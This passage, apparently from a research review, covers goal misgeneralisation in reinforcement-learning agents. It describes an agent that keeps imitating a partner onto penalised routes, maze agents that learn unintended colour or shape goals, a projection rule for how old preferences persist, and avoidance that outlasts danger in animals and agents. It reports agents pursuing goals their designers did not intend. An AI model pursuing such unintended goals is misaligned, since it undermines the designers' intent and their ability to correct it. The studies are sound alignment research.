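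It was still not a pure signalled reversal, because the −1 arrived only after the agent had made a mistake, as in an experienced reversal. More importantly, the reward rule stayed the same. Right spheres still earned a point and wrong ones still lost a point, but following the partner now led to the wrong ones. An agent that simply followed would have gone from getting +1 at each sphere to getting −1. An agent that was trying to visit the spheres in the right order would have had a reason to stop trusting its partner, but no new values to learn.

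### Why the agent kept following

The agent had little need to use its reward input during training, because its partners were almost perfect and, while it followed a partner, the next sphere nearly always gave a positive reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen their agent copy incorrect routes, and they give the same reason for not being surprised. They also found a neuron that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward, but this doesn't show that the rest of the network ignored reward. A more direct test would be to change only the reward input from −1 to +1 just after the agent enters a wrong sphere and check whether it acts differently.

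The agent also had little practice at finding the order by itself. In a small, empty world with four spheres, Bhoopchand and colleagues had watched an earlier agent learn first to move about, then to follow its partner, then to remember the route, and finally to do without the partner by trying out spheres and inferring the order. They wanted to study copying, so they trained their main agent with a curriculum that prevented this last stage. The worlds became larger and harder whenever the agent was gaining enough from its partner, and easier whenever it was gaining too little. The resulting agent, which Shah and colleagues tested, could not solve the task without a partner.

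Lack of practice explains why the agent failed to find the right order, but it explains less well why the agent did not stop, which would have prevented further losses. Avoiding spheres is not hard to learn in this environment. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, report that agents trained without a partner ended up avoiding the spheres altogether, which they call "risk-averse" behaviour. The tested agent, however, had never needed to learn to avoid them.

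Two of the episodes recorded in 2022 are harder to explain by a lack of practice. In both, the partner showed the agent the correct route for 900 steps. In the first episode, the partner then disappeared, and the agent continued on the correct route alone. In the second, the partner switched to an incorrect route, and the agent followed. The agent did not need to explore in the second episode, because it had just had the same chance to memorise a rewarded route. But these are single episodes, and it would take many more to show how often the agent leaves a correct route to follow its partner onto an incorrect one.

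The full paper by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues lists the agent's goal as imitating the demonstration, which fits all of the episodes. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), by the same group, describes the goal as following the other agent, which does not fit a further episode from the original study. In that episode, the partner showed an incorrect route and then left, and the agent repeated the route alone. It would have had no reason to do this if it only wanted to stay with its partner.

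An agent whose goal is to imitate and an agent that never learned to connect its reward input with its choice of route would behave identically in all these tests. Further training with a mixture of good and bad partners, which Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed as a remedy, could help tell them apart. If the agent abandoned bad partners after a few such episodes, it had probably only lacked a reason to use its reward input. If it kept following them despite thousands of penalties, its habit of imitation would have to be more firmly established.

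### How hard the examples were to find

Edward Hughes, one of the agent's developers, pointed out the anti-expert failure to Shah and colleagues, who had not designed the agent to fail. Their page of videos shows randomly selected clips of the agent with the anti-expert. The main clips of the monster grid are hand-picked, but randomly selected ones are also available.

The researchers recall that the two grid environments took more work. They knew from the start which failure they wanted the monster grid to show, but had to adjust it quite a bit. The agents first learned to outrun the monsters and ignore the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In another version, the agents wandered without much planning, possibly because apples and shields were so plentiful that planning hardly mattered. The tree grid was originally meant to be a never-ending version of the monster grid.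 The researchers could not find an algorithm that learned to collect shields there, so they removed the shields, which left a simpler problem. They also tried many other ideas that never gave a result good enough to publish.

Keys and Chests was also built to demonstrate this type of failure. Matthew Barnett proposed it in 2019 as a simple environment for that purpose, and Langosco and colleagues adapted an existing maze game to match his proposal. They found the same behaviour in several training runs, so it was not peculiar to one network.

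Such a record can show that these failures happen, but not how often they would happen in environments that weren't chosen to show them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more systematic work, such as varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many lead to a wrong goal. In later, more systematic studies, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing levels over several orders of magnitude, and Brown and Young trained hundreds of agents with different histories instead of a few chosen to fail.

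*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) also simulates learning from a partner, but with rewards that change. Learners share a grid with an expert. Four locations are worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points, and every action that does not reach a positive reward carries a one-point penalty. The expert then leaves, and in one version of the test two randomly chosen locations swap values. Half of the possible swaps involve the location worth 75, so the most valuable destination moves in about half of the runs. Because the learners keep learning after the expert leaves, the test can measure how quickly they give up a destination that has lost value. The anti-expert experiment instead tested whether a network with fixed weights would respond to penalties at all.

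## How preferences from an earlier reward scheme persist

An agent that keeps learning after a reversal can come to avoid what it used to collect. What it avoids depends on how it recognised the object. An agent that collects red rings may be responding to their colour, their shape or some detail of the image that a person would not notice. If collecting red rings starts to lose points, an agent that responds to colour may avoid everything red, while one that responds to shape may avoid rings of every colour. Several maze experiments have examined which features agents learn to pursue, and one large study has followed what happens to those preferences when the goal changes.

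### Colour, shape and colour channels

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line in mazes. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Training had rewarded "yellow" and "line" equally, so the choice counts as a misgeneralised goal only if the designers wanted lines.

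In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) explain this apparent preference for colour over shape by how the agent sees the objects. The agent receives a shrunken copy of the picture, and the shrinking made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore redrew the objects in pure colours, used a small five-by-five maze, and removed the dead ends so that an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. The simpler maze also cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, which let them train over 1,000 agents.

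The researchers trained 100 agents that all learned to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains in. In a test with a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. Retraining with a different seed could therefore change the preference.

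The likely reason is that the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so the network can learn to find a yellow line from either. If it relies on the red grid, it can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so the agent goes to the gem. A network that relies on the green grid can detect both objects, and the line has the advantage of its familiar shape.

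To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and offered a new set of agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as they would if they relied on the green grid, where a red line does not show up. The first preference accounted for a little over half of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). One agent, however, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The researchers also warn that their simplified mazes may be too uniform for a network to learn meaningful generalisations.

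Reversal tests are difficult in practice because agents with equally good training scores can respond to different things. A penalty on green objects might change the behaviour of an agent that relies on the green grid but barely affect one that relies on the red grid. Testing a single trained agent will not reveal this difference, and testing even a few dozen may miss rare cases. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

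A single agent's preference may also vary from one maze to the next. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment in which they could specify only some goals to the agent directly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choices were often inexplicable. The paper explores the explanation that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, which it calls implicit goal conditioning. If that is right, an agent that picks the gem 89% of the time might pick it every time in most layouts and never in the rest. Experimenters should therefore use the same layouts before and after a reversal, because a change of layout could look like a change of preference.

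### Training on one object and then another

The maze study by Brown and Young is the most systematic look at how a new goal affects an old preference. Their mazes are eight-by-eight grids in which each cell has a one in five chance of being a wall. The twelve goal objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). One agent trained on each object for three million steps. Copies of each agent then trained for another three million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis covers the resulting 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object with no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298.

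For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, each of which was a separate test environment. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so they could easily have behaved erratically.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the held-out pairs that were not near-ties, the scores correctly identified the object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of cases. This figure measures how well each agent's choices fit a single ranking, not how well anyone could predict that ranking from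 the agent's training.

Shape generally influenced the rankings more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with their yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the relative influence of shape and colour also depended on the object. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on red diamonds had a strong preference for red things and only a weak preference for diamonds. The two studies used different networks and drew their objects differently, so neither supports a general rule about colour and shape.

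Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. One agent was trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. It came to value crosses but still had a strong preference for diamonds and for blue things, which an agent trained only on red crosses did not have. This pattern held across the two-stage agents, which valued a feature that appeared only in their first goal much more than did matched agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

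When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Presumably it had little to learn, because it already headed for red things and could find red crosses without attending to their shape. The training curves fit this explanation: reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but for some pairs of goals it did not drop, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

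Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds, individual cases could be flukes, so the averages over many agents are better evidence.

### The projection rule

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young propose a small model of how preferences change in training. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value is roughly the sum of the weights of its features. The symbols are the same as in the earlier formula for reward but mean something different here: φ lists the features of an object, and w holds the values that the agent has learned, not the rewards that the experimenter sets. The value of an object is

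v = φ · Sw

The matrix S, called the saliency matrix, allows the agent to learn some features faster than others and to confuse one feature with another. If the object is alone in the maze, the probability that the agent goes to it is

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ)

An object with a value of 0 therefore has an even chance. Training increases the objective

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

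The first term is the expected reward for reaching the goal. The second is a bonus for unpredictability, which keeps p below 1. An agent with a larger τ pursues its goal less reliably.

The rule for updating the weights follows from differentiating J in three steps:

dJ/dp = 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p) = 1 − τv, since (1 − p)/p = e⁻ᵛ

dp/dv = p(1 − p)

dv/dw = Sᵀφ

Multiplying them gives the gradient:

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

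The weights therefore only ever move in the direction Sᵀφ, and they stop moving when v reaches 1/τ, the target value. The size of the total move is whatever brings the goal to its target:

new w = old w + [(1/τ − old value of the goal) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The weights that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training moves the agent's weights to the nearest point on it, a move called a projection.

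In a small example, the agent has weights for three features, (red, cross, ring), which all start at zero. S is the identity matrix, so the agent learns every feature equally fast and confuses none of them, and τ is 0.2, so the target value is 5. A red cross is φ = (1, 1, 0). Its value has to rise from 0 to 5, and the two features share the increase equally, so the weights become (2.5, 2.5, 0).

Now the goal changes to a red ring, φ = (1, 0, 1). The red ring already has a value of 2.5 because it is red, so it needs only another 2.5, which is split equally between the red and ring weights. The weights become (3.75, 2.5, 1.25).

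| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The last row reproduces all three findings. Cross keeps its weight because nothing in the second stage involves crosses. Red, the shared feature, gains weight. Ring ends up with half the weight it would have had without the first stage. Brown and Young point out the strong resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, which predicts similar effects. One is blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

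The full model has 57 adjustable numbers shared by all 298 agents, compared with 4.8 million weights in each network. From an agent's training history alone, it predicts which of two objects the agent will reach more often in 87.71% of pairs. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, which is closer to how the researchers scored the rankings, lowers the figure to 79.03%. A version that uses only the last stage of training gets 77.28% and 71.69% on these two measures, so the earlier stage clearly matters. But a version without the order of the stages gets 87.10% and 78.58%, almost as high as the full model. The study therefore gives good evidence that old goals continue to affect agents' preferences, but much weaker evidence for the rule's account of how the order matters.

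### Replacing the second reward with a penalty

Brown and Young never penalise an object, so their study contains no reward reversal. The calculation below is this reference's own extension of their rule, not a result from their paper. It replaces the reward of +1 in the second stage with −1, so the objective becomes

J = −p + τh(p)

The first factor of the gradient is now −1 − τv instead of 1 − τv, so learning stops when v = −1/τ, which is −5 for τ = 0.2.

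After training on red crosses, the agent has weights of 2.5 for red, 2.5 for cross and 0 for ring. It then loses a point whenever it reaches a red ring. The red ring's value has to fall from 2.5 to −5, and this drop of 7.5 is split equally between the red and ring weights. The new weights are −1.25 for red, 2.5 for cross and −3.75 for ring. The table shows the results for four objects, assuming that blue and diamond still have weights of zero. The percentages are the chance that the agent goes to the object when nothing else is in the maze.

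| Object | Value before the penalty | Value after | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 1.25 | 99% | 78% |
| Red ring | 2.5 | −5 | 92% | 1% |
| Red diamond | 2.5 | −1.25 | 92% | 22% |
| Blue cross | 2.5 | 2.5 | 92% | 92% |

The agent still pursues red crosses, because the positive weight of the shape outweighs the negative weight of the colour. But it now tends to avoid red diamonds, although it has never been penalised for one. An evaluator who tested only one of these shapes would conclude either that the old preference had survived or that the agent had learned to avoid red, depending on the shape.

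The rule gives a different result when the penalty falls on the original goal. If the agent starts to lose points for red crosses, their value has to fall from 5 to −5, and the weights become (−2.5, −2.5, 0). An agent that had never earned anything from red crosses would end up with the same weights after the same penalty. Under this rule, an old preference therefore survives a reversal only through features that the penalised object lacks.

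The order of the two stages also matters more than it did with two rewards. When both objects earn reward, red ends with a weight of 3.75 whichever comes first, and 3.33 if the agent trains on both at once. These weights are close enough to explain why the version of the model that ignores order did so well. When one object earns reward and the other a penalty, red ends at +1.25 if the penalty comes first and −1.25 if it comes last. If the agent trains on both together, or alternates between them many times, red ends at 0, cross at 5 and ring at −5. The aversion then no longer spreads to other red things, because the agent has learned that colour doesn't distinguish the good object from the bad one.

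### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that a penalty and a reward of the same size have equal and opposite effects, and that learning continues until the value reaches its target. But an agent that touches red rings less often receives fewer penalties to learn from, so its aversion may well stop short of −5.

It also assumes that the agent learns colour and shape equally fast, but Brown and Young's agents did not. Their fitted value of τ is 0.698, which makes the target about 1.43 instead of 5, and untrained agents start with slightly negative weights. With these numbers and the fitted saliency matrix, an agent trained on red crosses learns mostly about the shape. It already values red rings at −1.34, so a penalty with a target of −1.43 barely changes that value.

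The penalty has more effect if the agent first trains on red diamonds, which teach it more about colour. Penalising red rings then lowers red's contribution to an object's value from 0.67 to 0.28. The value of a red plus falls from 0.49 to 0.14, and the chance that the agent goes to one falls from 62% to 54%. The aversion still spreads, but red remains slightly attractive. The example with the identity matrix shows the direction of the effect but probably exaggerates its size.

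The assumption most likely to fail is that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. A network could learn to avoid red rings without avoiding red objects in general. Brown and Young's results suggest that combinations of features do matter to some extent. When they fitted a separate value to every object for each agent, the average error was 0.092, compared with 0.125 when they built the values from separate features. In their predictions from training history, adding pairs of features to a simple model without confusion between features also reduced the error, from 0.177 to 0.161.

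### When the rewards really do change sign

*Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an experiment that trained an agent through repeated reversals. The agent moved around an endless grid and picked up coloured items. At any time, either red or blue items were worth +2 and the other colour was worth −1, and these values swapped every 150,000 steps for 2.1 million steps. The agent was not told when a swap had happened, so it had to learn this from the rewards it received.

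The main comparison agent was a deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns a value for each action. After every swap, it needed a lot of new experience to overcome its old values, and its performance declined with repeated swaps. A larger store of past experience made this worse, because the agent kept relearning from rewards that no longer applied.

The paper's own method did better by splitting the value estimate into a slow-changing part and a fast-changing part. For example, if the slow part settles on 0.5, the average worth of a red item, the fast part only has to supply a correction of 1.5 in either direction, whereas a single estimate would have to move by 3 after every swap.

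The DQN's trouble came partly from its small size. A network with twice as many parameters started slowly but caught up with the new method, and its performance did not decline even when the researchers extended training to six million steps. So slow adaptation to a reversal does not necessarily mean that the agent has a deep-seated preference. The experiment can't confirm or refute the penalty calculation, though, because it did not test whether a penalty on one item spread to items that shared a feature with it.

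### Testing the prediction

Simply changing +1 to −1 in Brown and Young's mazes would not test the prediction, because each step subtracts 0.1 points and reaching the object ends the episode. An agent that reaches a penalised object on its tenth step loses 1.9 points, while one that avoids it for the full 200 steps loses 20. Even with the discount factor of 0.95 that Brown and Young used, the losses are about 1.4 and 2.0, so the agent would learn to seek the object.

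A better second stage would give the agent another goal to pursue. Agents could first train on red crosses or red diamonds, then move to mazes with a black plus, which earns a point and ends the episode, and a red ring, which takes away a point without ending it. A control group would train in the same mazes with a harmless ring. In Brown and Young's equations, even a harmless distractor loses value during training because going to it keeps the agent from the goal, so this control group is necessary.

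The experimenter would then freeze the networks and place each agent in mazes with one object at a time. If the projection rule is right, the penalised agents should touch red pluses and other unfamiliar red objects less often than the control agents do, but touch blue crosses about equally often. If they avoid only red rings, they have learned about the combination of colour and shape. If they touch everything less, they may have become less active in general. Reversing the order of the two stages would be a sharper test, because the rule predicts that the agent will then find red things more attractive. Each condition would need many random seeds.

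An existing benchmark could support a larger version of this experiment. *CRoSS* (Denker and Gepperth, 2026) simulates a small wheeled robot that faces one object at a time. The 150 objects combine five colours, five shapes and six symbols, and these features determine whether the robot gains or loses reward by driving into the object. The robot trains on a series of tasks with four objects each, and each new task replaces one of the four with an object the robot has not seen. An experimenter could therefore record how the robot treats each new object before it has received any reward or penalty for hitting it. Because the robot always earns reward for approaching, the experimenter would have to measure avoidance by how often it stops short of a collision.

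## What agents learn from penalties and how far it transfers

The penalty calculation in the previous section treated losing a point as equal and opposite to gaining one. This symmetry stops holding as the agent learns, because the agent returns to the rewarded object and avoids the penalised one. It therefore keeps collecting evidence only about the rewarded one.

Some reversals are harder to discover than others because the agent has to touch red to find out that its reward has changed. An agent that touches red in 99 rooms out of 100 will usually discover a new penalty in the next room, but one that touches red in 1 room out of 100 will take 100 rooms on average to discover that red now earns a reward.

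A penalty also gives an agent less information about what to do than a reward does. A reward for going to red specifies one behaviour, while a penalty for it leaves every other behaviour open, including walking round the object, keeping to the other half of the room and not moving at all. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews two procedures that psychologists distinguish. In passive avoidance, an animal avoids harm by not doing something, such as stepping into a dark compartment. In active avoidance, it has to do something to avoid harm, such as jump a barrier. Penalties for touching objects nearly always create a passive avoidance task, which an agent can solve by standing still.

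### The hot-stove effect

A learner that repeats what went well will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying the options it overrates, but it has little chance to correct its underestimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this bias the hot-stove effect, echoing Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either.

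Denrell (2024) gives an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner twice tries an option whose payoffs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two payoffs average more than 0, it tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen.

If the first two payoffs average +1, they add up to 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more payoff follows, and the expected estimate is −2/3, or about −0.67. Early bad luck therefore affects the final estimate more than early good luck does. Over all possible starts, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative one. If the learner gives up completely after a bad start, the average is −0.235 by Denrell's formula.

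This learner correctly takes a plain average of its data, and its bias comes from how much data it collects. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, which allow correctly for the size of their samples. Their beliefs are right on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners still end up too pessimistic, and a minority of optimists balances them out. Most agents in a group could therefore undervalue an object even if they are well designed.

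Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, because the learner keeps trying things that seem bad. Some of those things really are bad, so the designer of a reinforcement-learning agent faces a tradeoff when setting the rate of random exploration. An agent that moves at random one step in twenty will eventually discover that red has become valuable, but it will also receive a penalty for each accidental touch while red is still penalized.

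### Why avoidance outlasts the danger

Psychologists encountered a version of this problem in the 1950s. Richard Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to avoid a shock by jumping a barrier when a buzzer sounded. The leading explanation at the time was Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, in which an animal learns to fear a signal and then finds escaping it rewarding. According to this theory, the dogs should stop jumping once they no longer fear the buzzer. Krypotos and colleagues recount that the experimenters sounded the buzzer repeatedly without shocks, which normally reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the shock device was turned off for good.

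The simplest explanation is missing information, because a dog that always jumps never learns that staying has become safe. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* makes this point about a strain of rats that avoid shocks almost perfectly. But these rats responded less by the end of a session without shocks, then avoided again at the start of the next session, even though they had some evidence of safety by then.

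In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) showed people directly that a shock they had learned to avoid no longer came. Participants first learned that a blue lamp meant a shock was coming and that clicking a button would cancel it. The experimenters then took the button away and stopped the shocks, so everyone saw the blue lamp at least eight times without harm. Participants' danger ratings and sweating both fell. When the button came back, many participants clicked it again.

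Clicking has no downside, so clicking just in case is hardly irrational. Vervliet and Indekeu describe an earlier experiment in which avoidance did have a downside. Hungry rats could escape shocks by jumping onto a platform, but they could not reach their food from there. After their fear had gone, the rats returned to the platform as soon as it was available, even though the shocks had stopped.

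*Measuring maladaptive avoidance* offers two explanations for such cases. The animal may still fear the signal, or avoidance may have become a habit, an action that no longer depends on what it achieves. Some evidence suggests that more training makes avoidance more persistent. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats with 20 days of avoidance training lost their fear more slowly than rats with 8 days, and kept avoiding. But judging by its title, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found no such effect from having avoided at all.

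Avoidance usually fades eventually. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that were first able to escape just as the shocks stopped. They escaped faster and faster over the next 20 trials, even though there was no longer any danger. They began staying past the time when the shock used to come only after about 270 trials.

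### When a harmful object becomes valuable

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) ran the closest equivalent with artificial agents, which learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method. In one maze, a valuable goal lay at the end of a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15% as much lay the same distance away in the open. Ordinary agents chose the valuable goal 73% of the time. Prasad then trained agents with an extra penalty for having lava in view, and at the highest penalty they never chose the valuable goal.

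Prasad then removed the extra penalty and continued the training. Five agents now chose the valuable goal 20% of the time on average, with a margin of error of 39 percentage points. One agent recovering completely and the other four not at all would give these figures. The figures were the same in a second maze, where a tile on the short route to the goal had given shocks.

By contrast, some agents had learned to pursue a reward, lingering on a tile that gave a bonus and neglecting their goal. When the bonus stopped, they left the tile completely, while agents that still received it spent 68% of their time there. An agent on the tile gets immediate feedback that the bonus has gone, but an agent that keeps away from the corridor gets no feedback about changes there.

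Behaviour learned from rewards can persist too. Prasad also trained agents that discounted the future steeply and so settled for a small reward nearby. After the discounting returned to normal, they still ignored a larger reward further off, even though nothing had ever penalised them for going there. A behaviour seems to persist when it keeps the agent from the experience that would correct it, and avoidance does this more reliably than pursuit.

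Prasad first tried to remove the fear with a bonus for taking the feared route, but this failed because the agents never went there to collect it. Adding a penalty to the safe route and shrinking it to zero during training did work. Afterwards, in the original mazes, agents chose the feared route 93% of the time in the lava maze and 90% in the shock maze. Agents that had never been afraid chose that route 73% of the time in the lava maze, so the treatment may have left a slight aversion to the safe route, although the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

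An evaluator can use this method when a reversal makes a harmful object valuable. If a learning agent keeps avoiding red, the evaluator can block the alternatives until the agent has touched red several times, then reopen them. An agent that then goes to red had only lacked information, while one that returns to its old route resembles the people who went back to clicking the button. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached their salt lever without being forced to try it first, but their bodies had signalled the change.

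### Lava in new places

All of this concerns an object the agent already knows, in a familiar place. Agents did poorly in early tests of whether they would avoid the same hazard in a new place. In the lava task of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the 2017 suite by Leike and colleagues, an agent practised reaching a goal past a lake of lava in a single layout. The test then moved the safe crossing one cell up or down. Both standard algorithms did badly, which is unsurprising because a memorised route had been enough in training.

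Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, asked how many training layouts an agent needs. Each grid was five cells by five, with one lava cell worth −1 and one goal worth +1, both in varying positions. An episode that reached neither within 50 steps scored 0. The researchers trained deep Q-networks on sets of up to 1,000 layouts and tested them on new ones.

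Even after training on 1,000 layouts and scoring perfectly on them, the networks still walked into lava in some of the new grids. Earlier work by other researchers achieved perfect generalisation in similar grids with 10,000 layouts, which is a large number for a hazard that is always the same colour and fills one cell of 25.

Two additions cut the number of lava deaths significantly, even with few training layouts. One was an ensemble of nine separately trained networks, whose values the agent averaged before choosing a move. If one network wrongly rated a step into lava as the best move, the other eight usually outweighed it in the average. The other was a blocker, a classifier that learned from stored experience which moves had led straight into lava. At test, it blocked any move it rated too dangerous, and the agent tried its next choice. If it blocked every move, the episode ended.

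With more than 100 training layouts, agents that used the blocker reached the goal less often than agents without it, probably because it blocked too many safe moves.

Neither an ensemble nor extra regularisation helped significantly in a simplified CoinRun, where the agents trained on 10 to 200 levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the reason was the longer delay between the fatal action and its result. In the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later. The rewards may also have contributed. Agents lost 5 points for running out of time, the same as for falling into lava, so apart from any discounting they had no reason to prefer running out of time, which the researchers counted as acceptable.

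The ensemble was still somewhat useful in CoinRun. Falls were more likely after its members disagreed about the value of a situation, so an agent could use that disagreement to decide when to ask a human for help.

### Penalties the agent never sees

In those lava tests, the agents had received the penalty many times in training. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studied agents that never observe some of their rewards. A simulated robot waters plants in a room of ten by ten cells. It earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant. It sees these rewards only in the left half of the room, but the rewards in the right half still count.

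The robot fills the gap by learning a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for each action from the cases the robot has observed. When both halves have the same plants, this works almost perfectly, and the robot waters both properly.

The researchers then put cacti in the right half only. The robot lost a point each time it watered a cactus, but it never observed the loss. It could tell cacti from ordinary plants, because its input marked an ordinary plant as (1, 1, 0) and a cactus as (0, 1, 1), but it still watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants. The reward model's error was over two billion times larger for the unobserved rewards than for the observed ones. This ratio overstates the problem, because it mostly reflects how tiny the error was for the observed rewards.

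In the last experiment, the robot could observe the results of watering both plants and cacti on the left. The right half also contained unfamiliar plants with other codes. The robot watered the type coded (1, 0, 0) about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants on the left. It hardly ever watered the other four types.

A small calculation that is not in the paper reproduces this pattern. If a plant's value is a weighted sum of its three numbers, the smallest weights that give +1 for a plant and −1 for a cactus are (1, 0, −1). The type coded (1, 0, 0) is then worth +1, and the others are worth 0 or −1. So the robot may have treated the first number as a sign of a good plant and the third as a sign of a bad one. That rule fits its training but is only a guess about anything new.

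To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different starting points. The models' outputs are similar for familiar plants but can differ for unfamiliar ones. The cautious robot repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved its behaviour against the average of the worst five, or against the single worst.

| Plant type | Waterings per episode without caution | With the worst 5 of 10 | With the worst 1 of 10 |
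|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

The cautious robot watered the most tempting unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as before and watered familiar plants more. Some of this improvement may come from using ten models instead of one, which tends to make predictions more accurate. Comparing the cautious robot with one that averaged all ten models would have shown how much the caution itself contributed.

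Caution also lost the robot no information here, because it could not see the results of its actions. When rewards are visible, a robot that leaves an unfamiliar plant alone gives up the chance to learn whether the plant needs water. The same caution would then produce a hot-stove effect, in which the agent keeps avoiding an option and so never learns whether it is good, even though it has never tried it.

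### Agents with built-in fear

Other researchers give an agent a separate fear signal. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, used a simulated pavement where stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct signal that the road is bad. The researchers showed a memory network 38 short sequences of an agent heading for the road. The network then penalised the learning agent whenever the similarity between its last few steps and those sequences passed a threshold.

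Agents without fear lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150, and agents with a medium threshold lasted 135. An older method, which had no threshold and penalised the agent a little at every step, reduced survival to 61 steps. When every step adds a penalty, the best way for an agent to limit the total is to end the episode early by walking into the road.

In a follow-up, *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026) raised average survival from 117 to 142 steps, an increase of about a fifth. The two averages lay about four standard deviations apart (d = 4.08). This is enormous by the standards of psychology, but the standard deviation here measures variation between five repeated runs, which was small. With or without fear, the agents almost never reached the goal, and their average task reward was zero to two decimal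 places.

A car-racing game in the same study gives the most direct comparison of approach and avoidance. The researchers taught some agents to favour the middle of the track and others to fear driving off it. Agents that favoured the middle lasted up to 88 steps, compared with 33 for untreated agents. Agents that feared the edge did no better than untreated ones, and at one threshold they lasted only 18 steps (d = −7.08). The researchers conclude that avoidance training does not suit a task that requires approach. Crashing also ended the fear penalties, which may have contributed to the poor result. Although agents that favoured the middle lasted longer, they earned less than half of the untreated agents' task reward because they drove so conservatively.

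The stored fear in this system cannot fade, so if the road became safe, the memory network would still penalise every approach to it. The agent would cross only if it found a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty.

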